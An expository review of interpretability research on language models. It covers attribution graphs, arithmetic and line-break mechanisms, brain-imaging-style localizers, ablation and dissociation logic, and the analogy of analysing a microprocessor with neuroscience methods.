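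Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another from layer to layer, and if the model really does this, the shorter graph does not show it.

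The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so it failed to capture a fair amount of what the MLPs do.

### From a prompt to a graph

The table sets out the procedure and marks where human hypotheses enter.

| Step | What happens | What a person decides or assumes |
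|---|---|---|
| 1. Train | A transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs | The training text, the number of features and the sparsity penalty; that a few features at a time can describe an MLP |
| 2. Replace | Features take the place of the MLPs' neurons | That the features compute the output in the same way as the neurons |
| 3. Freeze | Attention weights keep their values from the prompt | That the interesting step isn't the choice of where to attend |
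| 4. Correct | Error terms supply what the transcoder missed | That the missing part doesn't contain the interesting step |
| 5. Trace | Software computes the influence of each node on later ones | Which prompt and which output token to explain |
| 6. Prune | Software drops the least influential nodes and edges | How much influence to keep |
| 7. Group | Researchers label features and merge similar ones | What each feature means and which differences matter |
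| 8. Test | Researchers suppress or add features in the original model | Which features to change, how strongly and in which layers |

Step 2 alone is too inaccurate. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones the original got right without being very confident. The error terms in step 4 make the replacement's output exactly match the original's on the prompt under study. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original.

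Step 3 also fixes the divisors used in layer normalisation. With these and the attention weights held constant, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight measures how well the direction that s contributes lines up with the direction that t detects, after any attention heads have carried s's contribution to another position. For example, a target feature might have three inputs. The first has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. The second has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −0.4, so it contributes −0.2. The third is an error term that adds 0.3. The target's value before its threshold is the sum, 1.3.

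Even a short prompt can produce millions of these edges. To prune them, the software first ignores the signs and converts each target's inputs into shares. In the invented case, the first input's share is 1.2 / 1.7, or 71 per cent. If the target in turn supplies half of the input to the answer's logit, the first input has an influence of about 0.35 on the answer by this route. Adding up all the routes, with A as the matrix of shares, gives

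total influence = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, a threshold that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. This pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes, but hundreds may remain.

The researchers then label the features and merge related ones into "supernodes". In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for completing the acronym. A different question might have required keeping them separate. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this manual work, but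 *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to get from the graph to the final circuit.

The researchers check these findings mainly by intervening on the original model. In most interventions, they set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is nearly certain to have the predicted effect on the features it influences directly, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Effects that pass through several features, and especially changes in the answer, are better evidence. The researchers also tried different layers and generally reported those with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

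The method can still produce results that contradict its users' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, but they found that it picks candidate rhymes in advance. When they later added features for a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

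### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds any two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so the researchers could measure each feature on all of them instead of guessing its meaning from examples. They plotted a feature's activity on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to a range of totals appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

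For "36+59=", the attribution graph has separate routes for the answer's approximate size and its last digit. On the first route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for totals near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for totals ending in 5. The answer, 95, is the total ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This account is simplified, and Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision.

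The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. They are needed because no single feature can add two inputs directly. Suppose a feature should respond whenever the total is 5. Its value before the threshold is a sum of one part that depends on the first number, u, and one that depends on the second, v. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

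If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular pairs. The same restriction applies to the transcoder, so these features may take this form partly because of the tool used to find them.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Even the first result doesn't rule out the method taught in school, because someone who misread 36 as 39 and carried the 1 would also get 98. Suppressing either last-digit feature left the route for approximate size mostly intact, which is more informative because in the school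 method the tens depend on what the units carry over.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They found the same features as before in the graph for the answer 95, and no step that looked like carrying. They suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that do the addition develop separately. The graph is incomplete and may have missed a carrying step, but the model's explanation is poor evidence that there is one.

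The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sums. In a list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This example is good evidence that the feature has a general role in addition, and a dataset of arithmetic problems would not have included it.

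### Rotations, heuristics or both

Before this work, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They used activation patching on four models and found circuits in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It worked well with only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of these MLPs.

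Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates this neuron and several others with different rules, and their small contributions together favour 158. The researchers drew up a list of rules by looking at neurons' activity. A program then classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons for each operation as heuristics, counting a match if the overlap between the prompts a rule predicted and those that activated the neuron exceeded 0.6. The 91 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how broad the rules are.

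Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead began with how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they found that the vectors for successive numbers contain repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, along with a component that grows steadily. They added a period of 100, partly because people count in base ten, and described each number a by nine values:

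a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one period, this would trace a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. With four, it is like a set of clock dials that turn at different speeds. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each dial. They took the idea from the small transformer that learned clock-face addition. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

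| Period of the dial | 36 | 59 | Total angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

On the last dial, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so an imprecise reading would give only the approximate size of the answer. The other dials could then determine the exact number, much as the two routes do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

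To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its vector for the first number with the helix's version of a different number. This raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector for that number. A version made from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just anything. For multiplication by 1.5, though, the helix raised the logit less than the nine directions did, by 5.16 against 6.65, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

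Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain any difference between their accounts. The accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin's rules and also responds to one position on the dial with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model stores numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as broadly consistent with both accounts, but note that some important features, such as those for answers beginning with 9 or 95, don't fit a description based on repeating waves.

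The choice of method probably explains much of the remaining difference. Researchers are likely to find a collection of rules if they classify neurons one at a time, and will find rotations if they fit waves and the fit is reasonably good. None of the three accounts resembles the method taught in school, but they disagree about whether the computation is ordered. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J's middle layers construct the total and its later layers read it out. The attribution graphs also have an order, since features for pairs of digits feed into features for totals. Ameisen and colleagues therefore speak of a "graph of heuristics", although their evidence comes from other models.

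### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) applied learned features to a less familiar task, predicting line breaks. Some documents, such as old emails and court rulings, start a new line before the text exceeds a fixed width. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks well, even though it receives the text as tokens rather than laid out on a page.

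One of their prompts had lines 50 characters wide. The current line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. Only eight were left, so the correct prediction was a line break. To get this right, the model has to track the current line's length, the usual width and the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism without features, by patching activations and training simple classifiers, and made little progress. They had not thought to separate the current position from the line's width, and did not expect the model to store the width only at the line-break tokens. They also looked for each quantity along a single direction.

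The researchers got a better hypothesis from an attribution graph, which contained features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current one. Together these activated features for the number of characters remaining, which combined with features for "aluminum" to predict a line break. The features were hard to interpret at first because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the researchers wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured how active each feature was at each position.

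Ten features tracked the number of characters since the last line break. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Other families of features tracked the line's width and the number of characters remaining. This description was accurate but complicated. If ten features encode the position and another ten encode the width, a full account of how the model compares them could need up to 100 interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax".

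They found a simpler description by averaging the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The curve itself is one-dimensional because a single number, the character count, specifies a point on it. Mathematicians call a shape like this a manifold. The ten features correspond to overlapping stretches of the curve.

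The model represents counts along a curve that winds through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct. On a straight line, neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42 would have to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be enormous. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A researcher who looked only for a straight line would still have seemed to find one, because a linear formula predicts the count from the activations very accurately (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect).

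The curve also makes it easy to detect the end of a line. In a simplified version, suppose the model represents a count of i characters by an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a width of k characters by 2k degrees. An attention head rotates the count by 16 degrees and compares the two:

score = cos(2i + 16° − 2k)

The score is highest when eight characters remain (i = k − 8), whatever the width. For a width of 50, this happens at 42 characters. If the model stored both quantities as plain numbers and multiplied them, the score would keep rising with i instead of peaking near the end of the line.

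Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that do something similar with the real curves. A single boundary head gives about the same output whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model combines several with different offsets. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Given one place where a new line should start and one where it should not, this boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time.

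The interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the six dimensions that hold the character count, predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also predicted a mistake. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of changes to code they attend to the symbols "@@". Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminium diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. They tried 180 pairs of characters in all. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were associated with code. The researchers compare the disruption to a visual illusion in which a misleading cue changes how long a line appears.

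The researchers did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles several possible next words of different lengths. Other models may also vary. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer in which a counting curve formed during training just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the relevant dimensions had no effect early in training and did more damage as the curve formed, which is further evidence that this kind of model uses the curve.

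### The comparison with place cells and boundary cells

A place cell is a neuron that is most active when an animal is in a particular place. Different cells respond to different, overlapping places, so their combined activity indicates where the animal is. A boundary cell responds when the animal is at a certain distance from a wall or other edge. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features for character count to place cells along a one-dimensional track, and they compare the features for the number of characters remaining to boundary cells.

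The comparison helps explain how features that each respond to a broad range can together represent one quantity precisely. Features for higher counts also cover wider ranges, just as people and animals represent larger numbers less precisely. Neuroscientists have also often found that the activity of many neurons lies on a low-dimensional curve or surface.

However, the comparison does not seem to have guided the search. By their account, the researchers used the attribution graph to find the features, then found the curve from those features. They did not use what neuroscientists know about place cells to predict something new about the model and test it. They call the analogies imperfect and suggest closer collaboration between the fields could be useful.

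Place cells are neurons in a brain, whereas the ten features belong to the dictionary, which training pushes to use few features at once. That pressure might itself divide a smooth curve into overlapping stretches. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in similar ways, so the division isn't arbitrary, but they were all trained under the same pressure. The evidence for the curve itself is stronger because the curve also appears in averages of the model's own activations, which don't depend on a dictionary.

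### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples they explain only a small part of what the model does.

Frozen attention is one of the main problems with attribution graphs. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but it omits the interesting part, which is how the head found the name. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to show which pairs of features make a head attend to a position. The line-break study depended on this extension because what its boundary heads do depends on where they attend.

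In other cases, the error terms hide the mechanism. When the researchers gave the model a request for malicious software in garbled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error terms. These have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Inactive features cause a related difficulty. A model may answer a question because something has suppressed the features that represent being unable to answer, but the graph normally leaves those features out because they are inactive.

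The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Grouping similar features by hand avoids this problem for one prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism. Labels can be wrong too. Using only text examples, the researchers had labeled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a general feature for totals ending in 5. They could correct the label because they had plotted the feature's activity on all the sums, but no such complete set of cases exists for a topic like refusal.

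Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But when they made the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the results were similar one layer later and increasingly different after that. Researchers still disagree about whether learned features are worth these complications, and Ameisen and colleagues expect graphs built from ordinary neurons to be informative too.

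### Repeating the method on a known mechanism

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building the graphs. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then worked together on replications and extensions, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is especially useful because it compares the method's results with an earlier explanation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and studied how the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found in 2023 that MLP neurons in the model suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

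The replication recovered part of this mechanism. Several of the most influential features promoted larger numbers, and in ordinary text they tended to be active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But some hardly depended on the starting year. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Others were very narrow. One contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. These narrow features look more like entries in a table than parts of a general comparison.

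Goodfire also found features with no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One promoted even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active between contrasting words, such as just before "cons" in "pros and cons". Another promoted small numbers, which works against the right answer for many starting years.

These differences could come from the transcoder or be details that the earlier study missed. Goodfire chose its features using the single prompt about 1711, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many prompts. Some of the narrow features may therefore matter only for starting years close to 11. The comparison also relies on how much each feature adds directly to the logits. Suppressing the features and checking how the model's answers changed would have been a stronger test.

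## Language units found with a brain-imaging method

Gurnee and colleagues compared their features to place cells, but knowledge of place cells does not seem to have guided their search. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) instead took a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain and ran it on 18 language models. They drew both their hypothesis, that some units specialise in language, and their contrasting inputs from neuroscience.

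### From the scanner to the residual stream

The brain-imaging method is a functional localizer, a short experiment that identifies brain regions by what they respond to rather than by location. A volunteer reads sentences and lists of made-up words in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity. Both tasks require looking at strings of letters, so a region that responds more to the sentences probably processes grammar or meaning. Neuroscientists call the regions found this way the language network. Most of it lies in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, and it responds much less to music or arithmetic than to language.

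AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 lists of twelve non-words, all from the human experiment. They recorded the model's activations at the last token after every layer. A "unit" in their study is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer, not an attention head or an MLP neuron. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units.

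For each unit they calculated a t-value, which compares the difference between the two conditions with how much the unit varies within each:

t = (sentence average − non-word average) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for sentences and non-words. Suppose a unit averages 0.6 on sentences and 0.4 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Its t-value is 0.2 / 0.046, or about 4.4. A unit whose activations are all 20 times larger has the same t-value, because the factor of 20 cancels.

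The researchers ranked the units by t-value and called the top 1 per cent the model's language network, though they also tried smaller fractions. Researchers choose the cut-off; for example, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar search for "grammar units" that kept the top 5 per cent. A percentage cut-off selects units in any model, even one with no specialisation, so the ranking alone is not evidence of a language network.

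Tests with new stimuli gave better evidence. In people, the language network responds most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to "Jabberwocky" sentences (real grammar with invented words), and least to scrambled non-words. The selected units showed a similar pattern, and they also responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

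To test how closely the units resemble the brain, the researchers also used them to predict brain activity in people who were reading. When they used only 0.03 per cent of a model's units, the selected units predicted this activity better than randomly chosen ones in both datasets. At 1 per cent, the size of the network in the main experiments, there was no reliable difference in either dataset.

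### What happened when the researchers removed the units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the selected units in ten of the models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. For comparison, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, and repeated this three times. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without its language units, but still completed the sentence correctly when random units were removed instead.

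The table gives average scores, in per cent, on three sets of language tests for five of the models.

| Model | Intact | Without top 0.125% of language units | Without top 1% of language units | Without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 69 | 58 | 69 |
| Gemma-2B | 70 | 45 | 38 | 60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 76 | 69 | 37 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77 | 75 | 56 | 76 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 78 | 55 | 41 | 76 |

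In all ten models, removing 1 per cent of units did far more damage when they were language units. On BLiMP, where the model chooses between two sentences and guessing gives 50 per cent, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-13B both fell to between 51 and 52 per cent. The effects of the smallest ablation varied much more between models. Removing 46 units from Gemma-2B lowered its average by 24 points, while removing 163 units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its average by less than two points.

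Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a less interesting explanation for the damage. Some units in a language model have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these values can ruin the model's output. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer picked out these units because of their large values, and that setting them to zero would have harmed the model whatever their function.

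The first half of this objection is weaker than it looks, because the t-value does not depend on a unit's overall size. To get a high t-value, an outlier would still have to respond differently to sentences and non-words, though some may well do so. The second half is harder to dismiss, and comparing the language units with random units does not settle it, because a random sample will usually contain few outliers. AlKhamissi and colleagues could have tested the objection by ablating unselective units with equally large values, or by replacing the language units' values with their averages instead of zeros.

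### Localizers for reasoning and for other minds

Neuroscientists have localizers for other networks too. The multiple-demand network responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, whatever the subject. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe or want. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for counterparts of both networks in ten models tuned to follow instructions.

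For the multiple-demand network, the researchers compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers up to 20. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story describe something that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

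The results were much weaker than those for language. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, only three models showed the expected pattern, in which ablating the selected units lowered scores more as questions got harder. In one of them, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, ablating these units lowered the average score from 40 to 32 per cent, while ablating random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, ablating either the selected units or random ones lowered the score from 49 to between 39 and 40 per cent.

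Removing the theory-of-mind units had a specific effect in four models. In others, removing random units sometimes did more harm. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 82 per cent of questions about false beliefs correctly when intact, 77 per cent without its theory-of-mind units and 47 per cent without random units. Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct fell from 51 to 18 per cent on these questions after removing either set of units, while its score on questions about true beliefs rose from 86 to at least 97 per cent. The damage seems to have made the model favour one kind of answer rather than lose one ability.

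Two members of the same team then helped run a larger test. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) examined 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effect of removing the top 1 per cent of units with the effect of removing control units, which were either random or had the lowest activation on the task. Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing the controls on any of six benchmarks. On the mathematics test, removing the units with the lowest activation hurt performance most.

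On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the units selected by the arithmetic localizer also mattered more than those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method may need broader stimuli or a different kind of unit. One complication is that activations in the residual stream can be negative, so the units with the lowest values were not necessarily inactive. But this does not explain why random units did about as much damage as the selected ones.

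### Double dissociation

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation does not show that the units are only for language, since a model that produces "foolfoolfool" cannot do arithmetic problems written in words either. By contrast, people with brain damage confined to the language network can often still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which one ability suffers while another survives, a dissociation. A single dissociation is ambiguous because the lost ability may simply be more fragile. If understanding a complicated sentence takes more of the brain's resources than adding 3 and 4, moderate damage anywhere might impair sentence comprehension first. A double dissociation, in which one patient loses language but keeps arithmetic and another shows the reverse, rules this out because no single ranking of difficulty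 can explain both patients.

Han, Andreas and colleagues reported results of this form in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026). For each of 46 tasks, they wrote pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They used attribution patching, rather than a localizer, to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the answer. They kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then set those neurons to their values from the alternative prompt and tested the model on the other tasks.

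| Ablated neurons came from | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about physical objects | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When the researchers ablated language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. When they ablated neurons for physical reasoning, the models drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Giving a model every task as text therefore doesn't make the earlier collapse into nonsense unavoidable. Zeroing alone doesn't explain the collapse either, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they used zeros. However, they intervened on different units and chose them by their estimated effect on an answer instead of by how they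 responded to sentences, and either difference could have affected the results.

The four kinds of task come from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a separate brain network. When Han and colleagues let an algorithm group the tasks by shared neurons alone, it came close to recovering the same four groups. Tasks of the same kind might have been grouped together because they use similar words, such as names of materials or feelings. The researchers checked for this directly and also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks and showed only a division between language and everything else. These checks make it unlikely that vocabulary explains the whole result. But the researchers point out that many of the 46 tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner, so the match with human brain networks is partly an assumption.

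Modularity is also a matter of degree, since most of the top neurons differed even between similar tasks. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds. Hanna and colleagues had found less structure in models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to build circuits for five language tasks, which test grammar or word meaning, and five tasks that need reasoning or knowledge. The median overlap in edges was 0.15 between two language circuits and 0.11 between a language circuit and one of the others, which is weak evidence for a language network. However, the language circuits worked better on other language tasks than on the rest. As in the work of Rai and of Bayat Makou, comparing what circuits can do led to a different conclusion from comparing their parts.

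Dissociations can depend on how researchers choose the units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looks for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. With one selection method, ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, while the English neurons were not reliably specific. A different method reversed this asymmetry. A researcher using only one method might have concluded that models process one of the two languages in a more specialised way.

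### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Hu and colleagues distinguish several claims that researchers often conflate when they say they have found "the units for" something. The table applies these distinctions to the language units.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence from AlKhamissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The units respond more to language than to other input | Strong, and it holds for new stimuli |
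| Causal relevance | The model's performance depends on the units | Good, though zeroing may exaggerate the effect |
| Computational role | Each unit performs a particular operation | Not tested |
| Organisation | The units depend on one another in a particular way | Not tested |

A selective unit need not be causally relevant. In human vision, researchers can identify an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

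Causal relevance does not reveal a unit's role, because an intervention can also disturb other parts of the system. In the zebra finch experiments, briefly silencing one brain region disturbed others, and zeroing 1,310 units in the residual stream could disturb every later layer in the same way. To establish a role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation a component performs and predict which later quantities will change and which won't. For example, a researcher might propose that a unit carries the information that the subject of a sentence is plural. Giving that unit its value from a prompt with a singular subject should then change "are" to "is" but leave the tense alone. AlKhamissi and colleagues made no such prediction about any unit.

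Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a learned movement, the activity of neurons in a region at the front of each hemisphere predicts that movement. At least three arrangements could sustain this activity during a delay: each hemisphere might maintain it alone, both might hold copies, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. So either side can maintain this activity, and the connection between them lets an intact side restore the other.

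Silencing one side alone would not have distinguished these possibilities, because the recovery could have come from the silenced side itself. The experimenters ruled that out only by silencing both sides. Language models also compensate for ablated components, so a similar comparison could be useful. A researcher could remove the language units from one layer, then from several, and measure whether those in later layers regain their normal values.

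### Reverse inference

If a model's "theory-of-mind units" become active while it is negotiating a price, a researcher might be tempted to conclude that the model is working out what the other side believes. The psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed this kind of argument in brain imaging in 2006 and called it reverse inference. It infers an unknown mental process from the units' response, whereas a localizer uses a known task to find the units that respond.

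The argument is only as strong as the units are selective. Suppose a unit is active on 80 per cent of inputs that require reasoning about beliefs and on 40 per cent of inputs that don't, and that half of all inputs require it. By Bayes' rule, when the unit is active, the probability that the input requires such reasoning is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

If the unit were active on only 10 per cent of the other inputs, the probability would be 0.89. The localizer doesn't measure how often the unit is active on other inputs. It compares false-belief stories with one control condition, and a negotiation may differ from both in dozens of ways. The results of Jamaa and colleagues make the inference especially risky, because the units selected with arithmetic mattered more for theory of mind than the units labelled as theory-of-mind units.

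Researchers who label learned features face the same difficulty. For example, Anthropic's team first gave the feature for adding 6 and 9 a label that was too broad.

### Three video games on one chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) investigated how far such methods could go with perfect data by applying standard neuroscience analyses to a system that engineers already understand. They used the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it.

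The idea goes back to an essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about repairing a radio. As Brown (2014) retells it in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer would trace the wiring, whereas a biologist would remove one transistor from each of a hundred radios and perhaps report a buzzing noise that is statistically significant across the set.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulated chip only started the games, because it was too slow to play them and had no controls. For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

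| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) The 186 transistors in the third row are the ones of interest. By the usual reasoning about lesions, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor. If the loss of another stops only Space Invaders, the two together make a double dissociation between the games.

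But the chip has no part devoted to Donkey Kong. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, which any program can use. A transistor may be essential to one game because only that game happens to need a certain operation while starting up. The result probably would not hold for a fourth game. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks depend on different parts, but not that either part is specialised for its task. The same caution applies to Han and colleagues' results, although such an accident is less likely there because they tested many tasks of each kind.

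Tuning curves, which neuroscientists often use to show how active a neuron is for different stimuli, were misleading in a different way. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before the chip drew a pixel, and plotted this against the pixel's brightness. Some transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness, much like cells in the visual system. But the researchers knew that none of the five they displayed directly helped set the brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, which also affected what was on the screen.

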